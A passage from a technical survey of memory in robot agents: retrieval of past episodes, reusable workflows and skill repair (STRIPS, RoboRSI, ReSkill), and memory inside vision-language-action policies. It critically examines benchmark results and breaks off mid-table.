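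Opening a tree can also fail in a new way, since one wrong choice near the top hides everything below it. On 30 questions about 3.3 hours of recordings from the physical robot ARMAR-7, the researchers examined 20 answers that were wrong or incomplete. Retrieval contributed to 19 of them. In one, the model opened an occasion on which the robot had grasped the milk, but not the most recent one. Poor summaries contributed to seven, including one that said only that the robot had "performed various actions", which was too vague for a model to judge whether to open that branch. Retrieval was still the main source of errors in H²-EMV two years later. Bärmann and colleagues also suggest that versions without learned rules got worse between rounds because a larger memory makes it easier to retrieve the wrong thing.

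Both systems answer questions about the past and leave the choice of action to other software. A wrong answer to "where are my keys?" could send the user to the wrong place, and if a planner used the same search, the same mistake could send the robot there.

### Separate searches for episodes and rules

An agent may need both a record of a particular kitchen and general advice about kitchens, and one search may not suit both. *HIMM* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a separate search for each. Its agent explores simulated homes to find objects or answer questions.

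An episode's record is most useful in the place where it was made, so the system retrieves the episodes whose stored images look most like the current camera image. Two kitchens can look alike, so a vision-language model then checks whether the old images come from nearby locations. Among the episodes that pass, the system chooses the one with the most matches for the target object. The model then receives that episode's map along with the current one and uses both to rule out directions not worth exploring.

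The system finds relevant rules by comparing the text of the user's question with stored questions, using cosine similarity. Appearance would be a poor guide because the rules have to work in homes that look different. The system adds the rules attached to the closest questions to the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before its task. A language model wrote these rules, in forms such as "if this, then that", after reviewing 184 training episodes. To see where the agent had gone wrong, it was given the correct answers and reference routes, which a robot in someone's home would not have.

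With GPT-4o and both kinds of memory, the agent scored 65.6 out of 100 for its answers, and 48.7 when the score also counted how direct its route was. Without episodes, the scores fell to 60.9 and 41.1. Without rules, they fell to 62.3 and 47.2. Li and colleagues conclude that episodes mainly make exploration more efficient and that rules contribute more to the accuracy of answers. The first claim is well supported, since removing episodes lowered the route-adjusted score by 7.6 points and removing rules lowered it by only 1.5. The second is less clear, because removing episodes also lowered the answer score more than removing rules did, by 4.7 points against 3.3.

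### From a retrieved record to the next action

Once the system has found a record, it usually converts it to text and adds it to the planner's prompt. *A Glimpse into Long-term Physical Coexistence with Intelligent Robots* (2026) describes PHILIA, a system designed so that this text can't move the robot directly. PHILIA finds relevant notes by similarity search and reads only the passages it needs. Its agent weighs them with current observations, the robots available, their abilities and safety constraints, and then sends a structured request through a gateway. The stored text can still influence what the agent requests.

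BrainMem shows what such a prompt looks like. The system has three memories:

- Working memory holds the last five actions of the current task, whether each one succeeded, and what the robot is holding.
- Episodic memory consists of two graphs, one of past action sequences and one of where objects are.
- Semantic memory holds short lessons and guidelines that a language model writes after each task.

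When the agent fails a task, it can try again with feedback so that the system has more to learn from, but only the first attempt counts towards its score.

The system ranks its guidelines by a utility score:

utility = 0.7 × (successes / uses) + 0.3 × min(successes / 10, 1)

A guideline that succeeded in 12 of 14 uses scores 0.7 × 0.857 + 0.3 × 1, or 0.90. One that succeeded in its only use scores 0.7 + 0.03, or 0.73, so a single lucky result does not rank a guideline above a well-tested one. The prompt begins with up to 20 guidelines and an instruction to follow them whenever they apply. Next are action sequences that worked in the same room, lessons from similar tasks, the contents of working memory, and finally the current image and the list of possible actions.

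One of the paper's examples is the instruction to rinse some lettuce and put it on the countertop. Without memory, the agent repeatedly turns the tap on and off while the lettuce is elsewhere. It also leaves the lettuce on a counter and treats the task as finished. With memory, the prompt includes the lesson that an object must be in the sink before the tap is turned on. This makes "put down the lettuce" a more likely next action than "turn on the tap", so the agent puts the lettuce in the sink, turns on the tap and completes the task.

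The example is less clear evidence that the agent learned from experience. The paper's sample prompt for a similar task, cleaning a fork, also gives the correct order of steps in its general instructions, outside the retrieved records. If the lettuce prompt had the same instructions, the planner could have followed the right order without any past episode.

### What each memory added in BrainMem

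Ma and colleagues added the memories one at a time to see how much each contributed. They used GPT-4o as the planner and took the tasks from EB-ALFRED, a household benchmark in a 3D simulator.

| Version | Tasks completed | Change in points |
|---|---|---|
| No memory | 64% | – |
| With working memory | 68% | +4 |
| With episodic memory as well | 70% | +2 |
| With semantic memory as well | 76% | +6 |
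| With the feedback mechanism as well | 82% | +6 |

Together, the three memories added 12 points, half of them from semantic memory. The paper is inconsistent about which tasks these figures cover, but the first and last match its results for the basic set of 50 tasks. If all the figures cover that set, each task is worth two points, and adding episodic memory solved one more task. When the researchers ran the full system with the tasks in five different orders, its success ranged from 80 to 84 percent, so a difference of one task is weak evidence that episodic memory helped. Episodic memory made slightly more difference in another test. Removing the graph of past action sequences from the full system lowered success from 82 to 78 percent, and removing the graph of object locations lowered it to 80.

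Working memory includes a consistency check that warns the planner about impossible steps, such as washing an object when the robot is holding nothing. Removing this check lowered success to 70 percent, the largest loss from removing any single part. The check doesn't recall earlier tasks, so much of the benefit comes from keeping track of the current task, which a planner could do without a long-term store.

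The overall gain is more certain than the contribution of each component. Adding memory raised success on all 300 EB-ALFRED tasks from 56.3 to 75.0 percent with GPT-4o, and by 10.7 and 13.0 points with two other models of the same generation. Total token use rose by about 40 percent. The agent still often misjudged whether a task was finished. With GPT-4o, this error accounted for roughly 25 of 131 failures without memory and 22 of 75 with it.

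RoboMemory, which Lei, Cai and colleagues designed in 2025, is the closest rival in the paper's comparison. It also combines episodic, semantic and spatial memories, and it revises its plan during the task. According to Ma and colleagues, it learns mostly from successful runs, while BrainMem also learns from failures. With the same openly available model as planner, BrainMem completed 75.0 percent of tasks in four simulated test sets and RoboMemory completed 70.5 percent. The biggest difference was on long EB-ALFRED tasks, where BrainMem completed 74 percent and RoboMemory 66 percent. The two tied on long tasks in a second benchmark. The systems differ in other ways too, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of learning from failures. It also includes no trials on the physical robots RoboMemory was designed for.

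### Recalling what a user said

BrainMem's gains reflect both what the agent remembers and how well it plans. MEMENTO separates the two by keeping each episode's scene and goal the same and changing only the instruction. In the first stage, a user tells the simulated robot exactly which cup to bring and adds that it is their coffee mug. In the second, the user asks only for the coffee mug. A different-looking cup stands nearby, so the robot can't succeed just by finding a cup. Any drop in success between the stages should therefore come from the use of memory. The robot has perfect perception and movement skills, and the main tests guarantee that the needed episodes are among the five retrieved.

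In single-memory tasks, the agent needs one past episode. In joint-memory tasks, it needs two, because the request combines the goals of both.

| Planner | Full instructions | Single-memory tasks | Joint-memory tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 95.0% | 85.1% | 63.9% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 94.0% | 63.7% | 33.3% |
| Qwen-2.5-72b | 91.0% | 67.2% | 36.1% |
| Llama-3.1-70b | 90.0% | 66.7% | 8.3% |
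| Llama-3.1-8b | 68.5% | 35.0% | 8.3% |
| Qwen-2.5-7b | 53.2% | 27.4% | 5.6% |

GPT-4o leads partly because the researchers removed tasks that it had failed five times in a row. All six models are also old. Still, the tasks aren't unreasonable, since four students who received the same retrieved episodes completed all 20 tasks in a smaller trial.

The agents were good at recalling which object a user meant, but much worse at reproducing routines, such as arranging the room for playtime the way the user likes. In one case, the agent put the toys on a table because that seemed sensible, although a retrieved episode showed that the user wanted them on a bench.

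The paper identifies two bottlenecks. The first is too much information. Success fell for every model as the number of retrieved episodes increased, even though the needed episode was always included. Given 20 episodes and asked only to name the relevant personal knowledge, GPT-4o was right 95.7 percent of the time. So it could find the information in a long prompt but often failed to use it while planning.

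The second bottleneck is combining memories. Some of the drop on joint tasks would occur anyway, because two things have to go right instead of one. If GPT-4o succeeded at each half independently at its single-memory rate of 85.1 percent, it would complete about 72 percent of joint tasks. It completed 63.9 percent, or 23 of 36, which is only three tasks fewer. Llama-3.1-70b completed 8.3 percent, far below the 44 percent that the same calculation gives. GPT-4o's difficulty is clearer on tasks that need three memories, where it completed 22.0 percent of 41 tasks and the calculation gives about 62 percent.

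Shortening the episodes didn't solve the problem. On a sample of 30 tasks, GPT-4o scored 83.3 percent with either full episodes or summaries, but Llama-3.1-8b fell from 63.3 percent with full episodes to 43.3 percent with summaries. The full episodes also show a planner how to carry out a task step by step, and the smaller model apparently relied on that.

The researchers therefore kept the episodes and added a separate user profile, a graph that links each user to their objects and routines, with the steps of each routine in order. When an instruction arrives, a language model picks out personal references, such as "my coffee mug". The system finds the matching entries by similarity search, follows their links to related objects and places, and turns the result into plain sentences for the planner. The profile improved success on both single-memory and joint-memory tasks for all four models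 tested, with especially large gains on routines. In this experiment, the system still guaranteed that the prompt contained the right episodes, so the profile mostly restated information the planner already had, in a form it could use more easily.

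## Turning past runs into reusable workflows

Monday's record covers one spoon and one locked drawer. A robot that has put away many objects could store a more general workflow, such as opening a drawer, picking up an object and then putting it inside. To build such a workflow, the robot has to work out which details of its past runs mattered. Roboticists began working on this problem half a century ago.

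### Shakey's generalised plans

Shakey was a wheeled robot at the Stanford Research Institute that drove between rooms and pushed boxes. Its planner, STRIPS, used logical facts such as "box 1 is in room 2". For each action, the designers had listed the facts that must be true beforehand and the facts the action changes. In *Learning and Executing Generalized Robot Plans*, Fikes, Hart and Nilsson (1972) extended the planner so that it could store a finished plan and reuse it for other problems.

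Suppose the robot is in room 1 and has to fetch a box from room 2. The plan has two steps:

1. Go through door 1 from room 1 to room 2.
2. Push box 1 through door 1 from room 2 to room 1.

The simplest way to generalise this plan is to replace each name with a variable wherever it occurs. The result would work for any box, but only for bringing it back through the door the robot came in by. The extended STRIPS instead gave separate occurrences their own variables. It then went back over the proof that the plan works, to find out which variables had to be equal:

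1. Go through door d₁ from room r₁ to room r₂.
2. Push box b through door d₂ from room r₂ to room r₃.

The two steps now share only r₂, because the robot must enter the room that contains the box. The stored plan therefore also covers pushing a box into a third room, which the robot had never done.

STRIPS stored each plan with a table showing which facts each step needed and whether each fact came from the starting situation or an earlier step. If a new problem called for only part of the plan, the planner could use the table to pick out the steps it needed. For example, it needed only step 1 to get the robot into the next room. The program that carried out plans used the same table to find the latest step from which the rest of the plan would still work. It could then skip steps whose results were already true, or repeat one that had failed.

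This method requires a proof. A language model working from the log of a successful run doesn't have one, so it has to guess whether the task required that particular door.

### Voyager and Agent Workflow Memory

*Voyager* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2023) uses a language-model agent to build a library of reusable programs in the game Minecraft. The agent sets itself increasingly difficult tasks and writes a program for each one. It runs the program and corrects it using error messages and feedback from the game. Once a language model judges that the task is complete, the agent stores the program in the library with an embedding of its description, and later programs can call it. In *SoK*, a survey of reusable skills for language-model agents, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) write that Voyager covers every stage from discovering a skill to executing it, but only partly covers the evaluation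 of skills after that.

*Agent Workflow Memory* (Wang, Mao and colleagues, 2024) stores procedures for web agents as text instead of programs. A language model looks for recurring routines in successful runs and replaces details such as product names with variables. The system then adds these workflows to the agent's prompt for later tasks. It can learn workflows from example runs in advance or from the agent's own runs as it works. In the second case, a model judges which runs succeeded. Unlike a web agent, which can usually go back a page after a bad step, a robot can't undo a mistake such as dropping a glass.

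### Text, code, graphs and state machines

Jiang and colleagues define a skill by four parts: a condition for when it applies, a procedure, a condition for when it has finished, and an interface that other software can call. Workflow formats differ mainly in which of these parts they make explicit.

Text can leave all four to the reader. *Auto-Dreamer* (Ye, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of a stored procedure for cooling an object: put it in the fridge, wait, then take it out. People can easily read and correct such an entry, and a planner can adapt it to a kitchen with a different fridge. But the planner also has to decide how long to wait and whether the object is cold, and it may decide differently each time.

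Their system links each entry to the runs behind it. One model writes entries after every session, and a second periodically rewrites a group of them together, with access to the original runs. The new version replaces the old entries. Because the second model works on many entries at once, it can identify when several describe the same procedure, which is hard to do from one session. This approach has worked in text simulators and on websites, not on robots.

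Code fixes the order of steps, so a program that opens a drawer before reaching into it will do so every time. Code can also include checks between steps, but it is harder to adapt because a program can handle only the variations its author allowed for.

In a task graph, each node is a step, and the step's outcome determines which node comes next. *ReSkill* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives each node a skill to call, the objects involved, conditions for starting and finishing, and a limit on actions and retries. A node can pass, fail or return "unknown". The "unknown" result prevents the robot from treating a missing camera view as success. In a typical graph, a step that passes leads to the next one, while a failed or unknown step sends the robot's arms back to their home position. During development, nearly all of the graphs shrank to a few large steps, with the details and retries handled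 by code inside each step.

A finite-state machine divides an activity into phases, called states, and lists the events that lead from one to another. This suits a workflow that depends on what someone else is doing. For example, a robot that sees a bowl on the table should bring cereal if breakfast is about to start, but clear the bowl away if breakfast has just ended.

### A user's routine over five days

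*An Agentic Framework for Proactive Robots with Procedural Assistance Memory* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2026) tests this idea on a robot arm that helps at a desk without being asked. The user arrives with a bowl, eats cereal, works on a laptop and wipes their mouth. The robot can do six tasks, such as bringing the milk or throwing away the used wipe. About once a second, a vision-language model reads the memory and recent camera images, then either names a task or does nothing. An action policy carries out the named task.

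At the end of each day, the model reviews 200 frames of the day's video, the old memory, a summary of actions and any feedback from the user. It looks for things the user did without help and adds or changes rules so that the robot can act first next time. On the first day it wrote four states, for preparing the meal, eating, working and leaving. On the fourth day it added one for cleaning up. On the fifth day it only added alternatives to the triggers, the events that call for an action.

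The researchers compared this memory with a plain list of triggers and actions, using recordings of one user on five days. They labelled 1,146 frames by hand with the right task, or with "no action". The table shows the results on day five. F1 combines precision, the share of the system's proposals that were right, with recall, the share of the labelled frames in which it proposed the right task. A perfect score is 1.

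| Task | No memory | List | State machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bring cereal | 0.73 | 0.62 | 0.78 |
| Bring milk | 0.01 | 0.77 | 0.75 |
| Put cereal away | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.19 |
| Put milk away | 0.03 | 0.28 | 0.52 |
| Put bowl away | 0.07 | 0.11 | 0.60 |
| Throw away used wipe | 0.68 | 0.45 | 0.69 |

With either kind of memory, the system learned that this user takes milk with cereal. The state machine helped most with putting things away, where the right moment depends on the phase. On two tasks, the system did worse with the list than with no memory. With the state machine, the delay between help becoming appropriate and the system proposing it fell from about five seconds on day one to about one second on day five.

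An error in the list shows how phases can help. After seeing the user fetch the milk, the model added "Person holds the bowl" as a trigger for bringing milk. The system with the list then repeatedly proposed milk while the user was eating. The system with the state machine had no rule for bringing milk in the "eating" state, so it did nothing. The model could still use a rule from another state, because it reads the whole state machine as text and no software prevents this.

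The structure may not explain the whole difference. In the examples Lee and colleagues print, the list has no rule for throwing away a used wipe, but it has a rule for bringing a bowl to a user who arrives with a bowl. The list's scores could therefore reflect the particular rules the model happened to write, as well as the lack of phases. Both memories also made the system act more often when no action was needed. In the day-five frames that needed no action, the system did nothing 74 percent of the time with the state machine and 73 percent with the list, compared with 85 percent without memory.

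The daily revisions also helped when the routine changed. The researchers tested the memory from the cereal routine on a routine in which the user takes vitamins. On the first day, the system did worse with this memory than with none. After one revision, the memory did about as well as one built from scratch for the new routine, while the system with an unrevised copy continued to do worse than the system without memory. When the researchers switched from vitamins to cereal instead, the memory took until the third day to catch up.

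### How RoboRSI repairs a skill

The end-of-day revision has no admission check, so a new rule takes effect the next morning whether or not it is right. Wen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *RoboRSI*, describe a system that tests changes before using them. Its four agents, all language models, share the work:

- The Manager divides a goal into smaller tasks and decides which changes to accept.
- The Planner writes a plan for one of these tasks.
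- The Engineer carries it out.
- The Reviewer judges the result and proposes repairs.

RoboRSI arranges skills in levels. Base skills are single operations, such as detecting an object or moving the arm. Atomic skills combine them to reach a goal that the robot can observe, such as an object being in its container. Compound skills are programs that join several skills into one callable unit. Each skill has a postcondition, a test of whether it achieved its purpose. For an atomic task, the test has to use observations made after the last action, so a signal that the gripper opened doesn't count as proof that a spoon is in the drawer.

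**Finding the earliest failure.** When a run fails, the Reviewer lists the skills on the failed branch in the order in which they finished, v₁ to vₘ. A skill that another skill calls comes before its caller. If φₖ(τ) is 1 when the trajectory τ satisfies the postcondition of skill vₖ and 0 when it does not, the skill to repair is the one with the number

k* = min {k : φₖ(τ) = 0}

In development run 25, for example, the physical robot held a food wrapper in front of the right bin but never let go. The arm had first reached a position for viewing the bin, but the software wrongly reported that it had missed by 5.2 centimetres and 17.1 degrees. The model then tried to find another way, used up its limit of 28 tool calls, and passed on an incomplete copy of the steps for releasing an object. The earliest failure was the false report about the arm, but a repair aimed at the last visible failure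 would have changed the release.

The Reviewer may change only the responsible skill and the parts that belong to it. If the change affects how other skills call it, the system lets the Reviewer change those skills too. After run 25, the revised skill checked the arm's position again before treating the movement as a failure. It also replaced an incomplete release sequence with the full one in the robot's working memory.

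Confining a change limits how much damage it can do. Let p(q) be the share of all work that consists of task q, and A the set of tasks that could ever call the changed skill. Wen and colleagues show that the overall failure rate J obeys

|J_after − J_before| ≤ Σ p(q), summed over the tasks q in A

If the tasks that can call the skill make up 8 percent of the robot's work, the change can't raise or lower the overall failure rate by more than 8 percentage points. For a grasping skill that nearly every task uses, the bound is close to 100 points, so it gives almost no protection. The bound holds only if the change doesn't alter shared data or general prompts.

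**Replaying recent runs.** On the physical robot, the system runs software tests and feeds the new code stored observations from the four most recent suitable runs. These checks take few resources and can show that the new code recognises a bin that the old code rejected, but they can't show that the wrapper will land in it. For the revision after run 33, all four replayed runs had failed, so they could show whether the new code dealt with old problems, but not whether it would still succeed where the old code had succeeded.

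In simulation, RoboRSI can test a candidate skill more directly by putting it in a separate copy of the library and running the complete atomic task. To enter the library, the candidate needs at least two successes from different starting states, and the Manager must approve its code. One skill, for pressing a bell, was admitted after succeeding in two of three trials. This is a low bar, because a skill that works half the time would pass a two-of-three test half the time, and one that works 30 percent of the time would pass about 22 percent of the time.

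Wen and colleagues compared this procedure with unrestricted revision on one failed simulated task. RoboRSI traced the failure to two faults, one of which was a "do not regrasp" marker that stayed on after the robot released the object. Its revision changed 50 lines and succeeded from both test states. Without the step of assigning responsibility, the same agents produced two candidate revisions, which changed 104 and 63 lines. Each worked from only one of the two states, so neither entered the library. The comparison is a useful illustration, but one task can't show how often the approach helps.

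### Making a compound skill

RoboRSI also creates new workflows from repeated success. It proposes a compound skill when a task has at least three successful runs whose sequences of tool calls overlap by at least 60 percent and share a skeleton of at least three steps. It measures overlap using the longest common subsequence, which is the longest list of steps that occurs in every run in the same order, even if other steps come between them.

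Suppose a robot puts a spoon away three times:

| Run | Steps | Length |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | open drawer, find spoon, grasp, place, close drawer | 5 |
| 2 | open drawer, find spoon, approach, grasp, place, check | 6 |
| 3 | open drawer, find spoon, move cup aside, grasp, look into drawer, place, close drawer | 7 |

The longest common subsequence is "open drawer, find spoon, grasp, place". It has four steps, so the skeleton is long enough. The overlap must also reach 60 percent, but Wen and colleagues do not define what this is a percentage of. The four steps are 80 percent of the shortest run, 67 percent of the average run and 57 percent of the longest, so the robot would gain a new skill under the first two readings but not the third.

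The skeleton in the example leaves out closing the drawer, because one run omitted it, and moving the cup, which was necessary in run 3. A success count alone would not reveal either omission, so the new skill has to pass the same review and tests as any other change. If it fails in use, the agent goes back to choosing one step at a time.

Each time the robot uses the skill, the program finds the spoon and the drawer in current images and calculates the movements from them, instead of storing coordinates from earlier runs. This has the same purpose as Shakey's variables, but the values come from a camera instead of a list of facts. The skill still works if the spoon has moved across the table, but it might fail if the spoon is in another room.

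In a 3D simulator, compound skills raised the success rate from 21.5 to 29.0 percent over 600 pairs of runs with matching tasks and starting conditions. Median token use fell by 29.4 percent and median time by 17.0 percent. In 86 pairs, the robot succeeded only with the compound skills, and in 41 pairs only without them. Some of those 41 may be due to chance, but a good number of tasks went worse with compound skills despite the average gain.

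### RoboRSI's physical runs and simulator scores

The physical test took 104 development runs and 24 hours of operation, or about 14 minutes a run. A mobile robot with one arm picked up objects from a floor and put them in bins and buckets. People reset the room before each run and varied the objects and containers.

Wen and colleagues plot ten of the runs, which they chose afterwards to illustrate the course of development. In the earliest, the robot put away no objects. Later it put away several, and in some runs it finished the task and returned to its dock. After some of these complete runs, it put away only one object in another run. In a separate demonstration, it put away all five objects in one scene and all four in a rearranged one, with no changes to its skills in between.

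These runs do not isolate the effect of any revision. The tasks varied, the skills kept changing, and nobody repeated a failed task under the same conditions with the old and new versions. After the robot dropped a bath sponge outside its bucket, the system revised the placement skill and checked it against stored observations, but no matching physical trial followed. People also supplied some information that the system could not get from its own records, such as a speed limit for approaching an object. Four of the 53 classified reasons for revision required such information.

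The simulations allow a closer comparison because all of the systems used the same language model, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenETA was the strongest competitor in each test.

| Benchmark | OpenETA | RoboRSI | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO | 50.7% | 56.0% | 5.3 |
| LIBERO-PRO | 38.5% | 49.5% | 11.0 |
| LIBERO-Plus | 36.4% | 42.1% | 5.7 |
| RoboTwin | 21.3% | 24.0% | 2.7 |

On three of these benchmarks, RoboRSI improved its skills on the tasks it was scored on, while the other systems could not learn between attempts. On LIBERO-Plus, it used a fixed library from LIBERO on altered versions of the same kinds of task, such as ones with different lighting or wording, so that gain is better evidence that the stored skills are reusable. The gains on LIBERO and RoboTwin are small enough that they could be due to chance, given about 150 runs per system.

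Much of the advantage may also come from checking results rather than from memory. About two thirds of OpenETA's failures on LIBERO-PRO and LIBERO-Plus occurred because it declared a task finished too early. The same error accounted for 10 percent of RoboRSI's failures on LIBERO-PRO and 14 percent on LIBERO-Plus. An agent with the same postconditions but no stored experience would also avoid many of these errors. The comparison doesn't include such an agent, or a version of RoboRSI that keeps its initial skills unchanged, so it can't separate the effect of checking from that of memory.

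### When self-written skills don't help

In SkillsBench, a benchmark for language-model agents in general, skills that the agents wrote for themselves lowered success by an average of 1.3 percentage points compared with no skills, while curated skills raised it by 16.2 points, according to a survey by Jiang and colleagues. The survey attributes the loss to skills that were wrong or too specific. These results are not from robots, and curated skills may contain human knowledge that an agent lacks, so verification may not explain the whole gap.

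Testing a skill before storing it can catch a wrong instruction if the test includes a situation where the instruction matters. An overly specific instruction is harder to catch, because a skill written after a failure will often work in the scene where the failure happened, so the test has to use other scenes. RoboRSI's two required successes come from development states, which the system can also use while revising the skill.

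ReSkill has a stricter admission check. A coding agent, running on Claude Opus 5.5, writes and revises a robot's program in simulation. Each candidate first runs in three arrangements of the scene. If it does no worse than the current best version, it runs in all eight development arrangements, where it receives the score

J = 100 × (share of runs that succeed) + (average score for partial progress, from 0 to 100)

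A version that succeeds in six of eight runs and averages 85 for partial progress scores 75 + 85, or 160 out of 200. Promising candidates then run in further arrangements that test robustness. Finally, a supervising agent compares each one with the current version in test arrangements whose records the coding agent can't see. If the two versions are within four successes of each other over 64 runs, both must repeat the arrangements in which their results differed.

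Sun and colleagues made the rules stricter over time because candidates kept improving in the development arrangements but not in the test ones, where some got worse. Of 317 revisions with enough runs to compare, only 47 percent raised success, though the average change was a gain of 3.5 points. A system that stored every revision from this capable model would have kept many that had no effect or lowered success.

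One task was to put four tools into matching slots in a box. The tenth version succeeded in 33 of 40 simulated runs. The next two changed how the robot pressed down a pair of pliers, which seemed a sensible repair, but they succeeded in only 26 and 27 runs. ReSkill rejected both and returned to the tenth version. The agent then worked on tools that had entered their slots at an angle, and the next three versions succeeded in 35, 37 and 38 runs.

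The same task showed that a run can fail even when all its postconditions pass. In a late stage of development, 24 of 26 failed runs had passed every check inside the program, often because a tool appeared to be in its slot but was not lying flat. RoboRSI's rule for finding the earliest failure would return nothing here, since no postcondition had failed. The bath sponge failure was similar, because the check on the release did not match the result the task required. Someone or something outside the workflow has to judge the final result, which can be done automatically in a simulator but usually not in a home.

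The finished ReSkill programs averaged 83.6 percent success on ten simulated tasks. That figure is probably somewhat high because some of the runs it includes were also used to select the programs. On eight other tasks, the programs succeeded in 72 of 80 runs in a simulated copy of the real scene and 62 of 80 on the physical robot. Of the 18 physical failures, six came from perception, eight from contact with objects, and four from a step that ended too early or too late. The stored skills depended heavily on depth measurements. They succeeded in 41 of 47 simulated runs on a version of the tool task with accurate depth, but in only 2 of 32 on another version with less accurate depth.

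All this testing took more than ten thousand simulated episodes. At RoboRSI's pace of 14 minutes a run, the same number on one physical robot would take over three months of continuous operation. Robots that learn in people's homes will therefore have to rely on simulation or accept workflows based on much weaker evidence.

### Checking again before reuse

A workflow that passes a demanding admission check can still fail later if the robot's surroundings change. For example, a workflow that fetches forks from the bottom drawer could fail after someone moves them. Systems can reduce this risk by checking a workflow again just before using it.

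MeCo, a planning system for teams of robots, looks for a stored solution to a similar task to avoid planning from scratch. If the stored solution fails validation for the new task, MeCo makes a new plan. Similarly, RoboRSI returns to individual steps when a compound skill fails. ReSkill's finished programs don't call a language model, so they take little compute to run, but they can recover from failures only in ways the agent wrote into them during development.

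If a stored workflow doesn't fit the current task, a robot that can fall back to fresh planning loses only the time spent on the check, provided the check tests the assumption that no longer holds. For the forks, confirming that the bottom drawer exists and opens would not be enough. The robot would have to look inside, then search elsewhere if the drawer was empty.

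## Memory in the policies that move the robot

A planner can use the right records in its prompt to decide to open the bottom drawer, but an action policy has to pull the handle. According to *MEM* (Torne, Pertsch and colleagues, 2026), many leading VLAs have no memory and choose each movement from the current observation alone. A good plan doesn't help such a policy if the movement itself depends on something that happened ten seconds earlier.

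### What a single image leaves out

Two moments can look alike but require different actions, a problem called perceptual aliasing in *Simple Agentic Memory for Generalist Robot Policies* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). In one of Torne and colleagues' tests, a robot must put exactly two scoops of coffee into a grinder. If the grinder looks the same after one scoop as after two, a policy that sees only the present image cannot tell whether to continue or stop. Their policy without memory, π0.6, did no better than chance at deciding whether to add another scoop.

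Hidden objects cause the same difficulty. When a person put an object into one of four drawers and closed it, π0.6 opened the right drawer 25 percent of the time, the same rate as random guessing. In longer tasks, the robot can lose track of whether it has finished a step, such as putting soap on a dish. It can also keep repeating a failed grasp, because the scene looks the same after the failure as it did before.

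### Why a long history is costly and can mislead

Giving the policy all of its past images would let it use them as memory, but can make it respond too slowly. Most vision-language-action models process images with a vision transformer, a network that cuts each image into patches and compares every patch with every other, so the number of comparisons grows with the square of the number of patches. At 1,000 patches per image, one image needs about a million comparisons and 18 images processed together need about 324 million. If this takes longer than a few hundred milliseconds, the arm moves according to an outdated view.

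A long history can also lead the policy to learn false patterns. VLAs learn largely by imitating recorded demonstrations, and a person moving an arm to the left usually keeps moving it left a moment later. A policy given past movements can therefore predict the demonstrator's next movement well by copying them. On a robot, this copying would prolong a movement that has already gone wrong. Researchers call this causal confusion, and *HALO* (2026) lists such false patterns as one of two main obstacles to using attention over long histories in imitation learning.

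Text histories have a similar weakness. Torne and colleagues gave a policy the list of all its earlier instructions. Human demonstrations mostly contain "pick up bowl" once, followed by "place bowl in cabinet". If the robot misses the bowl three times, its list contains "pick up bowl" four times, and the policy performs worse because the list is unlike anything in its training data.

### MEM: video for seconds, text for minutes

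Torne and colleagues, most of them at the robotics company Physical Intelligence, divide memory by timescale. MEM keeps recent camera frames and joint positions, plus a short text summary of progress in the task. It splits the policy into two parts:

π(a, l′, m′ | history, m, g) ≈ π_low(a | recent frames, l′, g) × π_high(l′, m′ | current image, m, g)

Here g is the task and m is the current summary. The high-level part, π_high, writes the next instruction l′ and a new summary m′. The low-level part, π_low, turns that instruction and the recent frames into movements a. The summary therefore affects the movements only through the instruction, while the frames affect them directly.

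To limit computation, the encoder compares patches within each frame, and every fourth layer also compares each patch with the patch at the same position in earlier frames. For K frames of n patches, such a layer needs about Kn² + nK² comparisons. That is roughly 18 million for the 18 frames above, whereas comparing every patch with every other would take 324 million. The encoder then passes on only the current frame's patches, which now carry information from earlier frames, so the rest of the network processes no more visual input than it would without memory. MEM is trained on six frames, one second apart, and can later be extended to 18 frames covering 54 seconds.

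A language model first writes example summaries for the training episodes. It receives the list of subtasks, with a note of which succeeded, and keeps only what still matters. For example, it writes "I placed three bowls in the top right cabinet" instead of giving the colour of each bowl. π_high learns to write such summaries itself. Because they leave out failed attempts, they avoid the problem of the repeated "pick up bowl". But if the summary leaves out a failed pull on a locked drawer, that failure remains only in the video, for at most 54 seconds.

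The team tested MEM on physical robots. In two of the tasks, collecting the items for a recipe and cleaning a kitchen, the robot had to remember things for up to 15 minutes. Removing either the video or the summary made performance clearly worse. Each policy had only ten attempts per task or recipe, so small differences between versions mean little.

MEM also changed how the robot responded to its mistakes. The researchers fine-tuned the policy on recordings in which a human corrected the robot after it failed to grasp a chopstick or tried to open a fridge from the wrong side. With the failure still in its video memory, the policy learned to try a different height for the chopstick or the other side of the fridge. A policy without memory learned much less from the same corrections because it couldn't tell what it had already tried.

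Causal confusion did not appear in these tests. MEM did as well as π0.6 on skilled tasks that need no memory, such as folding shirts. Torne and colleagues credit varied training data, which included internet video and robot episodes of differing speed and quality. When they added the video memory only in the last stage of training, the policy used it noticeably less well. A laboratory with a small set of uniform demonstrations may therefore not get the same result.

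### RoboMME's sixteen tasks

MEM's designers wrote their own tests, so its results can't be set beside those of other systems. *RoboMME* (2026), a benchmark by Dai, Fu and colleagues, offers a common test with one simulated robot arm and one set of demonstrations. Its sixteen tasks fall into four groups:

| Group | What the robot has to do |
|---|---|
| Counting | Put a given number of cubes in a bin; place a cube on a target several times; swing a cube back and forth several times; press a button just as a moving cube reaches its target for, say, the fourth time |
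| Permanence | Lift the container that hides a given cube, after watching a video or after pressing a button; do the same after the containers have swapped places (two versions of each) |
| Reference | Pick up cubes that were briefly highlighted; pick up the block seen in a video; put a cube on the target it occupied right after a button press; put it on the first target it occupied |
| Imitation | Move a cube in the manner shown; insert the same end of the same peg into the same side of a box; retrace a pattern; follow a route around some sticks |

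The benchmark's team built 14 memory variants of π0.5, an openly available VLA. Those that stored images all had room for 512 tokens of memory, as many as π0.5 uses for its current view. The best was FrameSamp, short for frame sampling. It picks 32 past frames at even intervals and compresses them. Inside the part of the network that generates movements, the compressed frames then adjust a scale γ and a shift β that act on each layer's values h:

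h′ = γ × normalised(h) + β

At the start of fine-tuning, γ is close to 1 and β is close to 0, so the policy behaves almost as it did without memory. It then gradually learns when the past should change a movement.

The table compares FrameSamp with three systems discussed below. All four used 50 episodes per task and three repeats. The first two rows are RoboMME's reference points, and "correct subgoals" means the simulator gave the policy each next step.

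| System | Counting | Permanence | Reference | Imitation | All tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
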